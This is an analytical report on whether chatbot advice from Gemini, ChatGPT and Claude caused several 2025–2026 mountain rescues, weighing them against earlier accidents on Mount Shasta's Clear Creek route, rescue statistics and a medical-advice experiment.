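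### What officials tell climbers to carry

Five months earlier, after a rescue in March 2026, the sheriff's office had told climbers to bring an insulated jacket, a bivvy or emergency blanket, a first aid kit, and extra food and water even on a day trip, explaining that a rescue takes hours even under the best conditions. Sierra Daily News printed the notice in *Mount Shasta Rescue Highlights Key Safety Tips for Climbers* (2026).

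The Avalanche Center recommends a longer list of essentials for everyone in a party: a map and compass, a flashlight, extra food and warm clothing, sunglasses, sunscreen, a pocket knife, matches, a first aid kit, a charged phone and a locator beacon. The list also includes a stove and pot for melting snow, which would be little use on the bare slopes of Clear Creek in late August. The center's page for the Clear Creek trailhead adds a helmet because of rockfall on the upper route.

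After the August rescue, the Forest Service recommended much the same things: extra food and water, warm clothing, a headlamp, an emergency bivy and a paper map. It advised hikers to carry enough for a second day, which is easy for food, since the extra would weigh less than a kilogram, but hard for water above the springs.

Climbers can easily underestimate their need for warm clothing on a hot August afternoon. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center tells them to bring a down jacket, a balaclava and extra gloves in every season. By the center's rule, the temperature falls about three degrees Fahrenheit for every thousand feet of elevation, so the summit would be about 17 degrees colder than the party's camp, before any wind. At 11,000 feet, where the men spent the night, it would have been about eight degrees colder than at their tents.

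No report mentions the party carrying a paper map. The hikers' lack of warm layers and emergency shelter is harder to attribute to Gemini than their shortage of food and water, because nobody has reported whether Gemini left the layers and shelter off its list or the men left them at camp.

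## What caused the rescue: a comparison with earlier accidents on the same route

Several outlets reported that Gemini's advice caused the rescue, but they disagreed about how. Engadget wrote that the climbers needed rescuing because Gemini told them the climb would take only eight hours. The OECD's incident entry instead says that Gemini's packing list underestimated the provisions needed, which "indirectly led" to the stranding. TechRadar's headline blamed a "Google Gemini error".

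Either version of the argument requires three premises: Gemini's advice was poor, the hikers followed it, and with better advice they would not have needed rescue. The third is the hardest to defend because it depends heavily on which piece of advice one imagines correcting.

### Testing the argument

The sheriff's office and the lead climbing ranger, Nick Meyers, seem to disagree about how bad the advice was. The sheriff's office called the reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep" because it left the men with too little food and water. Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that the information "wasn't terrible", and that the men had "poor mountain sense" and made bad decisions on the climb. He does seem willing to criticize AI, since in the same interview he called another visitor's AI-made map "terrible, like really bad".

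The two judgements are compatible. The sheriff's office criticised the quantities, which probably left no margin for a slow climb, while Meyers judged the information as a whole, much of which may have been fine. The advice on quantities was poor, but nobody has shown that the rest was.

The hikers clearly followed Gemini's advice when they packed, since they said so and carried supplies for eight hours. It is much less clear that they were following it on the mountain. They expected to reach the summit by 11 a.m. and had no plan after that, and no report mentions them consulting Gemini again. At around 1 p.m. they debated among themselves and decided to carry on. They made the same decision at Mushroom Rock at 3 p.m., after hearing from two other groups.

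Neither agency has said whether Gemini mentioned the noon turnaround, the advice most likely to have kept the men out of trouble. That matters more than the missing figure for water. If Gemini did mention the turnaround, the men ignored it. If Gemini left it out, that was a worse fault than a light packing list, and the sheriff's office criticised the less important part of the answer.

If Gemini had recommended twice as much food and water and nothing else had changed, the men would still have reached the summit at around 7 p.m. and had to descend the same unmarked route with the same phone. They would have been more comfortable, but they probably still would have gotten lost.

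If Gemini had told the hikers to turn back at noon wherever they were, and they had done so, they would have turned around at about 11,600 feet, based on their average pace. They later came down from the summit at roughly 640 feet an hour, mostly in the dark and partly with an injured man. Even at that speed, they would have been back in camp soon after 5 p.m., with more than two hours of daylight left.

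It is uncertain whether the hikers would have obeyed a rule they had agreed on beforehand. At Mushroom Rock, one group correctly told them to go down, but they went up. The other group had encouraged them to continue, so this doesn't prove that they would have broken such a rule, but it suggests that good advice alone might not have been enough.

Meyers was kinder about the men's preparation in a later interview with Peterson (2026) for the High Country News article *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*. He said that plenty of people arrive unprepared or do no research at all, and that these three "did try", though he thought they "kind of turned their brains off". Gemini's effect also depends on what the men would have used instead. If they would have telephoned the ranger station, using Gemini made things worse. If they would have relied on YouTube and a trail app, which they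 used anyway, it may have made little difference.

### Accidents on Clear Creek with no reported chatbot

In 2020, a ranger wrote for the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center that rescues on the Clear Creek route usually involve climbers who get lost or slip on snow. The novice party got lost, as other climbers had on this route well before they could ask a chatbot for advice.

The closest match to the 2026 rescue is from May 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *2019 Mount Shasta Wilderness Search & Rescue* (2019) describes a 33-year-old man who set out alone after two hours' sleep. Snow blocked the road, so he parked 3.4 miles short of the trailhead and started climbing at 5:45 a.m. He reached the summit at 6 p.m. in a whiteout and lost his way soon after he started down.

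Just before 9 p.m. he texted his girlfriend a screenshot that showed him too far north, at about 11,000 feet on the Wintun Glacier. He told Meyers by phone that he would hike out by himself. A helicopter crew picked him up the following afternoon. The rangers said he got lost because of exposure, lack of sleep, climbing too quickly, poor navigation tools and unfamiliar terrain. Apart from the weather and the side of the ridge, his climb was very much like the one in 2026. Both times the climbers had a short night, reached the summit hours after noon, took a wrong turn on the way down and were rescued the next day.

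In November 2020 three 18-year-old men left the Clear Creek trailhead at 7:30 a.m. and reached the summit at 1:30 p.m., according to the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *2020 Mount Shasta Wilderness Search & Rescue* (2020). They climbed about 1,300 feet an hour, more than three times the novice party's pace. They were obviously fit, but the sun sets at around 5 p.m. in early November, and they came down in fresh snow and poor visibility.

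When the three hikers realised they wouldn't reach the car before dark, they searched Google and found what looked like a faster way down, according to RCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta*. They followed a creek until it dropped over a 15-foot waterfall. One of them climbed down the cliff against his friends' wishes, and the other two called 911 before their phone died.

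KOBI television reported that temperatures fell to the low or mid 20s Fahrenheit that night and that one of the three hikers was wearing a hooded sweatshirt, jeans and tennis shoes. Searchers found two of them the next morning near the trail at 6,800 feet. A helicopter crew found the third near Mud Creek at about 5,000 feet, well below the trailhead. He had minor cold injuries.

In this case, bad information led to the accident much more directly than it did in 2026. The men looked up a route, took it and were lost within a few hours, although no report identifies the page they found. In the advice RCNS and KOBI quoted afterwards, the sheriff's office told the public to plan ahead, dress properly, carry food and water and tell somebody their plans, but didn't warn them about Google.

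Both deaths on Clear Creek in 2025 also began with climbers losing the route on the way down. On 16 August, two men who had never been on the mountain reached the summit in the morning, well within the turnaround time. A storm was forecast, and they had no proper wet-weather gear. They strayed onto the wrong ridge and split up at about 11,000 feet to reach their camp.

The pair chose to part rather than being separated by the storm, though accounts differ on why. According to the rangers' account in the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Mount Shasta Wilderness 2025 Search & Rescue Incident Narratives* (2025), they could see their tent from a rocky edge, disagreed about the way down and split up. A sheriff's official told the magazine Climbing that they couldn't find the camp and went looking in opposite directions.

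One man reached the tent and spoke by phone to his partner, who sounded disoriented. Rain, snow and cloud then hampered the search. The next day a helicopter crew found the partner, who was 50, unconscious at the foot of a cliff. He died in hospital two days later from the effects of hypothermia. The rangers thought the death was easily preventable. The contributing causes they listed were the storm, inadequate clothing and equipment, ignored altitude illness and fatigue, the men's separation, and unfamiliar ground in poor visibility.

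It was not unusual for rescuers to find three novices in difficulty on Clear Creek at the end of August. The sheriff's official who spoke to *Climbing* said that accidents are common there at this time of year because the route attracts the least experienced people. In CBS News' *Injured hiker airlifted from Mt. Shasta after serious fall near ice sheet* (2025), a sheriff's sergeant said that the 2025 rescue was the sixth call from the east side of the mountain in a couple of weeks.

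The second death was on 12 September 2025. Matías Travizano, a 45-year-old Argentine with experience of other big mountains, had come alone and joined two men climbing at the same speed. They summited in cloud and drifted east on the way down. At about 13,500 feet they reached an icy snowfield at the top of the Wintun Glacier. They didn't want to climb back up to the route, so they tried to slide down the snow without ice axes to slow themselves.

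Travizano lost control and hit a rock. According to Sierra Daily News' *Man Dies After Falling 2000 Feet on Mount Shasta Wintun Glacier* (2025), he lay unconscious for five to ten minutes, then regained consciousness, moved and fell the rest of the way down the glacier. One companion was stranded on the ice until the third man, the most experienced of the three, talked him off it. The two found the trail again with a GPS device.

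Meyers told Climbing that the accident resulted from several bad decisions, but he did not count the missing axes and crampons among them, since climbers who stay on the route in good conditions need neither. "Remember, a route description is for that route," he said. The same is true of a packing list, so the rangers' equipment advice is sound but not enough for a climber who wanders onto a glacier. Similarly, if Gemini recommended enough food and water for eight hours, that was not enough for a climb that took sixteen.

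People give this kind of advice too. In December 2025, a hiker on the south side of the mountain told two teenagers that they could turn their walk into a loop by crossing Green Butte Ridge. The rangers wrote that this was true, but the ridge was covered in hard snow and ice and the boys were in tennis shoes. They slipped, stopped on a rock and had to wait there for two rangers.

These cases show that climbers on Mount Shasta can make every important mistake of the 2026 party without a chatbot. They can't show that Gemini made no difference to that party, and they don't prove that the climbers of 2025 hadn't used a chatbot. The rangers' account of the November 2020 rescue mentions a "shortcut" but not the Google search, which is known only because the sheriff's office reported it. If a climber in 2025 used a chatbot to plan the trip, the rangers might also have left that out or never heard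 about it.

### The October 2026 rescues

None of the reports on the rescues of October 2026 mentions a chatbot. On 12 October, a 19-year-old man and a 20-year-old woman from Salt Lake City called for help from 11,000 feet. ABC News reported that they had planned only a day hike while a friend went to the summit, and that they lacked adequate food, water and clothing. The temperature fell to between 14 and 16 degrees Fahrenheit that night. Their phones died after a second call at about 2 a.m., and searchers later heard them shouting from the bottom of Cascade Gulch, among cliffs 30 to 50 feet high. ABC News also reported that a 72-year-old woman had been stranded near the mountain for several days about two weeks earlier.

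A GPS device helped cause the rescue that followed. A 39-year-old man from Florida climbed alone by Avalanche Gulch and reached the summit on the afternoon of 18 October. *Bay Area Rescuers Brave High Wind, Falling Rock* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that his device then directed him down the Whitney Glacier, on the opposite side of the mountain from his car. He fell through a snow bridge into a crevasse at about 12,600 feet and badly injured his leg. He was wearing a sweatshirt and sweatpants, and spent two nights out before a helicopter crew could reach him.

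Climbers had strayed onto the Whitney Glacier before. In July 2020, a 47-year-old man who had also climbed Avalanche Gulch lost his way below the summit and ended up on the glacier, short of food and water. The rangers did not mention him using a device.

Reports of the October rescues don't mention AI, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that it played no part. After August, local reporters and the sheriff's office had good reason to ask about it. Peterson's article on AI in the backcountry, published on 23 October, describes two other Mount Shasta cases, a misleading map and a tent in a prohibited place, but neither is one of the October rescues. Meyers may have given his interview for the article before the Florida man's accident, so the article is weaker evidence about that case.

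### What would have changed without each factor

Reports of the 2026 climb mention six things that might explain the rescue. The table gives a judgement of what would probably have happened if each had been different and the others had, as far as possible, stayed the same.

| Factor | Would the party still have needed rescue without it? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed turnaround | Probably not | Left almost the whole descent for after sunset |
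| Darkness | Probably not | Made the route hard to see and a fall more likely |
| Failed phone | Perhaps not | Took away the party's map |
| Eight-hour estimate | Perhaps not | Shaped the supplies, clothing and schedule |
| Short supplies | Probably | Made the night harder and more dangerous |
| Knee injury | Probably | Slowed the party when it was already lost |

The missed turnaround and the darkness are one cause, because the party turned around too late to descend in daylight. Even at the local guides' pace, it needed to leave the summit by about 3 p.m. to be down by sunset, and it arrived four hours after that. If the men had turned back at Mushroom Rock at 3 p.m., they would still have been below 10,000 feet by sunset at the slow speed of their actual descent.

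The failed phone is harder to judge as a cause. In October 2019 a climber lost near Mud Creek Canyon called for help on a working phone. A ranger asked him for photographs of his surroundings, drew arrows on them to show the way and texted them back. The climber then found the trail and walked to his camp. The novice party made a similar call, but the phone it had been navigating with was dead, and photographs would have been little use because it was getting dark.

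With a working map, the three men might well have got back to their tents, though very late and very thirsty. But the man who got lost in May 2019 still needed a helicopter, even though his phone had shown him exactly where he was. The long day may also have helped drain the battery, since the party had been out for about 17 hours by the time it called for help.

There is little sign that the shortage of food and water slowed the party. The men were already slow well before their supplies should have run out, at around 11 a.m. if they used them as planned, and they were only slightly slower afterwards. They averaged about 365 feet an hour from camp to Mushroom Rock and about 345 feet an hour from there to the summit, over harder ground and in thinner air.

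The hikers may have rationed their water, and thirst could still have affected their judgement or footing. FOX Weather reports that they weren't feeling great at Mushroom Rock, but altitude could equally explain that. When they called at 8 p.m., however, they wanted directions. More water might even have encouraged them to continue, because running low is a good reason to turn back.

The knee injury happened after the party had called for help, and probably after it had left the route, so it did not cause the emergency. It may have made the rescue larger, though. Without the injury, the men might have climbed out of the canyon at first light and met the rangers on the way, or reached camp on their own.

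Once they were stuck, what they carried mattered a great deal, because a stranded climber may have to get through the night with nothing else. The American Alpine Club's *Mt. Shasta Annual Summary* describes a poorly prepared woman who called 911 from about 13,000 feet on Clear Creek at 10:39 p.m. She was uninjured and rescuers needed at least eight hours to reach her, so the dispatcher told her to shelter where she was until morning.

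The novice party had no warm layers or shelter, and a single night out in a storm killed a man on the same route in August 2025, so the sheriff's office was right to take the supplies seriously. But although the short supplies help explain why the night was dangerous, they do little to explain why the men were in the canyon. The OECD's causal claim, which rests on the provisions, is therefore weaker than Engadget's, which rests on the time estimate.

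### Whether the time estimate shaped the later decisions

A defender of Engadget's version can reply that Gemini's answer influenced the men's bad decisions. They chose their starting time, clothing and supplies believing that the climb took eight hours. That belief may also have led them to carry on at 1 p.m., since people who are ten hours into what they think is an eight-hour climb tend to assume the top is close. Peterson writes that they had overestimated their fitness, and a confident answer from a chatbot could easily have encouraged that. Meyers himself told Jefferson Public Radio that relying on AI could make inexperienced hikers overconfident.

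This is a good reply, and the time estimate was probably a contributing cause. If Gemini supplied the figure, as seems likely, its advice helped produce a plan that left no extra time for a slow party. A warning that novices might need twelve hours or more could have persuaded the men to camp higher, give up the summit or at least pack for a night on the mountain.

The reply is less convincing for the afternoon. By 11 a.m. the men could see that the estimate was wrong, because the eight hours were up and they were still far from the summit. If they were at 11,000 feet at 1 p.m., they had been gaining about 260 feet an hour and had more than 3,000 feet left to climb, so they would have reached the summit after midnight. If they were nearer 12,000 feet, as their average pace suggests, they would have reached it at about 7 p.m. They should have turned back in either case, and their debate about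 doing so shows that they knew something was wrong.

Other climbers have kept going too late in the day without misleading advice from a chatbot. Besides the man who summited at 6 p.m. in May 2019, a couple climbed Clear Creek that August in running shoes, reached the top near 5 p.m. and slept close to the summit. The next day they slid into a crevasse on the Whitney Glacier, which they had mistaken for their way down. The novice party would have been tempted to continue to the summit whatever Gemini had told them.

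A more reliable source might have given them a similar estimate, since the official climbing times also start at eight hours. A ranger on the phone would probably have told them to turn around at noon, which would have been far more useful to them at 1 p.m. than a better estimate or another litre of water.

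## Other trips planned with chatbots, and how common they are

Before the novice party, other hikers had planned trips with a chatbot and needed rescue. Two cases in British Columbia, in April 2025 and October 2026, look similar at first. In the summer of 2026, rangers on Mount Shasta also met two visitors who had trusted OpenAI's ChatGPT and run into less serious trouble. Reporters have treated such cases as a trend, but in at least one of them the chatbot may have had little to do with the accident.

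### Sneakers in the snow above Lions Bay

On 20 April 2025, two hikers became unsteady on snow while descending Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver. Volunteers from Lions Bay Search and Rescue helped them off the mountain. In a statement printed by the Squamish Reporter (2025), the team described ChatGPT and Google Maps as AI tools that are sometimes a poor choice for navigating in the mountains.

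Brent Calkin, the team's leader, told the Vancouver Sun that the hikers wore flat-soled sneakers and hadn't realised that there could still be snow higher up. The volunteers asked for their boot sizes, then brought up boots and ski poles. Landymore relayed Calkin's account in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*, for the website Futurism. Neither report mentions an injury.

Landymore writes that the pair "heedlessly followed" ChatGPT and Google Maps, but doesn't report what they asked or what answers they got from either tool. The route itself may have been fine, but Stephen Hui, who wrote a guidebook to local hikes, told the Sun that hikers can really only reach the summits there from July to October. A trail description that was correct for August would have been dangerous in April if it left out the snow. Hui found that ChatGPT gave decent directions for popular trails but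 worse ones for obscure trails. Calkin also tried ChatGPT and found that the quality of the answer depended heavily on the question.

Maria Masiar, a search manager with the same team, told The Narwhal in 2026 about some would-be songwriters who wanted to write a song about climbing a mountain and asked AI to suggest one. It suggested Unnecessary Mountain, which was too hard for them, and they needed rescue. Masiar gave no date, so these may or may not be the same hikers. If they are, they may have wanted a good subject for a song at least as much as a suitable hike.

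### The teenager on Crown Mountain

The second Canadian rescue became much more famous, and the first reports of it were probably wrong about the chatbot's part.

A 16-year-old from Vancouver took the gondola up Grouse Mountain one morning in early October 2026 and set off alone for Crown Mountain, the next peak to the north. He ended up on a small ledge on the Widowmaker Arete, a steep ridge that people normally climb with ropes. He phoned his mother and then called for help. A helicopter crew from North Shore Rescue couldn't get close enough to the cliff to lift him off, so two rescuers went down to a spot above him, built an anchor and moved him to where the helicopter could reach him. He was on board by 6:30 p.m.

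The first story to spread was that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had sent him there. MobileSyrup's *B.C. teen stranded on cliff after having AI plan his route* (2026) appeared on 5 October. In *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route*, on the outdoor website The Inertia, Haro (2026) wrote that the boy had asked Claude for a route at the top of the gondola, and that Claude directed him over Crown Pass and through Crown Couloir, a steep gully, before sending him "way off course". Tangermann (2026), in *Teenage AI Meat Proxy Stranded on "Widowmaker" Mountain After Following AI Instructions*, also blamed Claude, but wrote that it led him off the trail on his way back down.

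The boy then told CBC News that he had not planned to climb the Widowmaker and that the AI had not "coerced" him into it. *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026) reports that he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and AllTrails and had used Claude mostly to work out what to pack. On the mountain, he accidentally turned onto an unmarked route and kept going until the rock became too steep and smooth.

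The 16-year-old climber also spoke to the New York Times, whose report IT之家 relayed in Chinese in *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026). According to this account, he had climbed Crown Mountain before and used Claude while looking for a new way up. He meant to take Crown Couloir but mistook the Widowmaker for it, and he accepted responsibility for the choice of route. IT之家 adds that the Times report didn't specify what route information each of his tools had given him.

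The CBC and New York Times accounts don't fully agree. In one, Claude mainly helped the man with packing, while in the other it helped with the route. He could have used it for both. His account is first-hand, but he had a reason to defend his planning because strangers were mocking it. The rescuers' version presumably also came from him, on a day when he was very scared.

Each account mentions Crown Couloir. He may have got the idea from Claude or found it on a map, but the wrong turn was most likely his own mistake. A vague route description from any of the three tools could also have contributed.

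It is fairer to ask whether Claude should have encouraged the trip at all. Paul Markey, who managed the rescue, said that the boy had only climbed in indoor gyms and that nobody should attempt that terrain alone. No report mentions whether the boy told Claude his age or experience, or that he was going alone. If he did and Claude still helped him plan the couloir, its advice was poor, even though he never reached the couloir's proper line.

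The first version of the story continued to circulate after the correction. On 15 October, Gordon (2026) wrote in *AI can be a great tool*, for The Weather Network, that the boy's AI-assisted plan "led him directly into" the Widowmaker. She linked to the same CBC article that Peterson cites for the boy's use of Google Maps and AllTrails. She also advised readers to check AllTrails before a hike, which the boy had done.

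### A false map and a forbidden campsite

Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger on Mount Shasta, told the San Francisco Chronicle about two other visitors that summer, and Barmann relayed his account. A man hiking in the area showed Meyers a printed map from ChatGPT with invented route lines and wrong place names, which Meyers called "not even close to accurate". Peterson adds that the map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Neither writer reports what the man asked ChatGPT for or whether he had consulted anything else. He doesn't seem to have come to any harm.

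This is still the best evidence in any of these cases that a chatbot gave wrong information about a mountain, because an expert saw its output. Nobody has reported seeing Gemini's packing list for the novice party or Claude's answers to the teenager. The error is also easy to understand, because ChatGPT can draw the usual contours, labels and dotted lines of a map without matching them to the actual terrain.

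The other visitor was a young woman who camped in a closed area on the south side of the mountain, beside clear "no camping" signs. She told rangers that ChatGPT had said she could. Peterson said she insisted she had a right to be there. Again, the reports don't include what she asked ChatGPT or mention any other source of information besides the signs.

ChatGPT may have given her an answer that was true of most of the forest. The US Forest Service maintains areas on Mount Shasta's lower slopes for dispersed camping, which is camping outside a developed campground, so a general question about camping in the national forest could well have produced a yes. Her mistake was to trust that answer over a sign put up by the people who manage the land.

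Meyers said 2026 was the first year his team had seen "some AI fallout". He was referring to the map and the campsite as well as the August rescue, so most of the mistakes he counted did not lead to accidents.

### How many visitors use AI

The best figure on how many visitors use AI comes from Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming. Its superintendent, Chip Jenkins, told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information had gone "from zero to 26%" in about a year.

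The rise is probably real, but the zero is hard to believe, because ChatGPT was almost three years old in autumn 2025 and at least one visitor had surely used it. The park may not have offered AI as an answer before. "Travel information" is also a broad term, which presumably covers asking a chatbot for a hotel in Jackson as well as for a route up a mountain. Buckrail's *Grand Teton verify all park info before a trip* reports the park's advice to use AI as a starting point and then check the details, since AI can give outdated information or direct people to the wrong trail.

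Even a rough figure is useful as a base rate. Suppose that 26% of the climbers on Mount Shasta also plan with AI, and that it has no effect on their safety. About 26% of the people who need rescue, or roughly three in a dozen, would then have used it. Reporters could write an alarming and accurate story about each of the three, even though AI caused none of the rescues.

If using AI doubled a climber's risk, AI users would make up 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.74), or 41%, of those rescued, which is about five in a dozen. But with only a dozen rescues, five or more would involve AI users by chance about one year in six even if AI were harmless. The doubled risk would also raise the total number of rescues by about a quarter, from 12 to 15.

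### Rescues on Mount Shasta

A rise of three would be hard to see in Mount Shasta's yearly totals. The table covers 2019 to 2025, except 2021, and leaves out false alarms and climbers who got themselves down. Its figures come from the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Mt. Shasta Wilderness Search & Rescue Statistics* (2025) and the center's sheets for the earlier years.

| Year | Searches | Rescues | Deaths | Total |
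|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 18 |
| 2020 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 2022 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2023 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |

The worst year by far was 2019, before the public could use ChatGPT. The 2025 total was a little higher than in the years just before, but the US Forest Service called it consistent with averages going back to 1997. Meyers told Peterson that his office averages a dozen rescues a year and that 2026 looked like another average year. He also said it remains to be seen whether more AI use will mean more accidents.

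These totals are decent evidence against a large increase. If AI had made climbing several times more dangerous for a quarter of the people on the mountain, an average year would be surprising. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, especially since the number of climbers varies with the snow and weather.

### Rescues in Wyoming and British Columbia

Wyoming has far more rescues, so its figures should be more informative. Peterson writes that calls there "have actually gone down", with 312 so far in 2026 against 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. But the 2026 figure isn't comparable with the full-year totals, because her article came out on 23 October, with ten weeks of the year left.

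Another problem is that the count for a given year keeps growing after the year ends, presumably because teams file some reports late. Filpula Ankney (2025) reported 329 missions for 2024 in the first days of 2025. By that November, the Wyoming Office of Homeland Security's *Wyoming Search and Rescue (SAR) Summary Data* (2025) listed 377 for the same year. The 2025 total was 422 when Cowboy State Daily's *Budget-strapped search and rescue teams struggle to keep pace with risk-takers* (2026) appeared in February.

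| Year of the missions | Date of the count | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Early January 2025 | 329 |
| 2024 | November 2025 | 377 |
| 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 370 |
| 2025 | February 2026 | 422 |
| 2025 | October 2026 | 466 |
| 2026 | October 2026 | 312 |

The 2026 count covers only part of the year, so it is better compared with the state's partial count for 2025 than with the figure of 466, which would suggest a drop of a third. Wyoming had recorded 370 missions by 24 November 2025, or about 1.13 a day. The 312 missions by late October 2026 come to about 1.06 a day, roughly 6% lower. The number of calls has therefore probably stayed about the same or fallen slightly.

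The same state data don't record how anyone planned a trip, so they can't show whether AI is already causing accidents. The number of missions for hikers and backpackers fits that idea better. It stayed between 71 and 77 a year from 2020 to 2024, then reached 92 by 24 November 2025. Hikers are the people most likely to have asked a chatbot for a route, and chatbot use grew fast in 2025. But the number had also jumped from 47 in 2019 to 77 in 2020, when chatbots could not have been the cause.

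Rescue totals change for many reasons. In Teton County, which includes most of Grand Teton, missions rose from 79 in 2023 to 117 in 2024. Filpula Ankney reports that the county's rescue team attributed its high call volume to a new helicopter, which let it help in neighbouring areas. According to Buckrail's *TCSAR midyear rescue report fewer calls came in than last 3 winters* (2026), the team then had 45 calls between December 2025 and May 2026, down from more than 60 a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, visitors to the park reported using AI much more. The drop in calls doesn't show that AI made them safer, since winter calls depend heavily on snow and on how many people ski or snowmobile.

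The evidence from British Columbia is also mixed. Global News reported in the summer of 2025 that rescue calls in the province were about the same as in previous years. A year later, Masiar told The Narwhal that her Lions Bay team had received ten calls in July instead of the usual four or five. At least one of the ten resulted from bad information, but the causes she listed were dehydration, slips and falls, and she mentioned that it was wasp season.

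### Which rescues become AI stories

People use the term "AI" loosely, as the call that came from bad information shows. A group had planned a hike along the Howe Sound Crest Trail with Google Maps, which estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes for a trip that can take 8 to 14 hours. The error resembles the novice party's eight-hour plan, but it came from a map application. Google told The Narwhal that it designed the feature for streets and bases the times on standard walking speeds. Masiar still described the case as one where "AI has given false information". AllTrails, which many people would call an ordinary trail app, now has an AI feature for customising routes. A count of AI-related rescues could therefore double or halve depending on how AI is defined.

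Rescuers also don't ask every hiker about AI, or at least don't record the answer. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's form for 2025 lists possible causes such as poor judgment, unfamiliar terrain, exceeded ability and drugs, but has no line for where a climber got the plan. The August 2026 rescue could appear on that form as a case of exceeded ability and exhaustion, without any mention of Gemini. The known number of cases is therefore too low.

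Publicity has the opposite effect, making cases with a chatbot seem like a larger share of all accidents than they are. Two days before the Unnecessary Mountain rescue, the same Lions Bay team went to Brunswick Mountain, where hikers without mountaineering gear were stuck on steep snow near the summit. One had become separated from the group with a dead phone and walked a long way down a remote creek. A helicopter flew teams to the top just before sunset, and everyone was out by 1 a.m. This was the more serious emergency by ordinary standards, but the Squamish Reporter put it second, and Landymore retold only the Unnecessary Mountain rescue, which involved sneakers and ChatGPT.

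The Crown Mountain story spread even further. By 9 October, ntv had covered it in Germany in *Jugendlicher muss von Felsvorsprung gerettet werden* (2026), and in India the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) had run a story about a boy who trusted AI and climbed a mountain. A teenager who took a wrong turn with only a trail app would have made the local news at most. Owen (2024) reported a similar rescue for the Canadian Press, in which a visitor relied on a hiking app behind Grouse Mountain and hadn't expected snow.

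Trips that go well don't make the news. Grand Teton gets millions of visits a year, so if a quarter of its visitors use AI, they use it on a huge number of trips, and nearly all of those trips end without a rescue. Some of those visitors probably got bad advice and noticed in time. Others may have avoided trouble because a chatbot told them to carry more water or start earlier.

### The OECD's incident monitor

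The OECD's incident monitor mostly has the same problem. Its entries link to news articles, so it can include only what journalists have chosen to cover.

The OECD entry on the Mount Shasta rescue classes it as an "AI Incident" and lists physical injury as the type of harm and consumers as the people affected. The monitor marks both the summary and the explanation for the category as AI-generated, and a notice above them warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry therefore doesn't show that the OECD found Gemini responsible. An AI system read the coverage and wrote a plausible justification, and the entry doesn't indicate whether a person checked it.

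The quality of that reasoning varies between entries. The Mount Shasta entry describes Gemini's advice as leading to harm "indirectly". OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (2025) describes ChatGPT's involvement in the Lions Bay case as causing harm "directly", although even less was reported about what ChatGPT advised. That entry also leaves out Google Maps and lists physical injury as a harm, when the rescue team had reported only that the hikers were unsteady and got down safely.

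Counting the monitor's entries does not give the number of accidents. In November 2023 the monitor added OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023) and, six days later, OECD's *Google Maps AI Route Errors Lead Hikers into Danger and Trigger Rescues* (2023). Neither involved a chatbot, and both appear to concern the same nonexistent trail near Vancouver, which Google Maps has since removed. One entry describes a single hiker and the other describes several.

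The monitor is more useful for finding cases that English-language reporters might miss. The OECD's *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026) describes a man from Suzhou who asked a chatbot for a hike after an argument with his wife, then climbed Tonggongjian, the peak it suggested. According to the entry, the chatbot took his mood and fitness into account but didn't warn him about the difficulty or the equipment he needed. He was injured and trapped, and rescuers took several hours to get him out. If that summary is accurate, the chatbot's part in choosing the route was clearer there than on Crown Mountain. But this text is also AI-generated, so the case needs a better source before it can be treated as strong evidence.

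### What it would take to measure the risk

Rescuers could find out fairly cheaply whether people who plan with chatbots get into trouble more often. They could ask everyone they rescue how they planned the trip, and rangers could ask a sample of people who got down safely from the same trails. If 41% of the rescued group and 26% of the safe group had used AI, that would be consistent with AI users having twice the risk of needing rescue.

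It would take roughly 70 rescues to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Mount Shasta alone has too few, since at a dozen a year it would need about six years to reach that number. Wyoming's teams, which had around 90 missions for hikers and backpackers in 2025, could reach it in one year.

A difference between the groups still wouldn't prove that the chatbots were at fault, because beginners may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to need rescue. The survey would also have to record experience and compare beginners who used a chatbot with beginners who didn't.

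## Experiments on chatbot advice and the people who follow it

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot from that of inexperience, because researchers randomly choose who uses one. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with climbers. The closest large experiment comes from medicine, where people without training also describe a situation to a chatbot and then have to decide what to do.

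### Medical advice from chatbots

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults to play patients in ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

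When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

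Some of the loss occurred because users left out information the models needed. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete. In seven of those the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and in the other nine the user never did.

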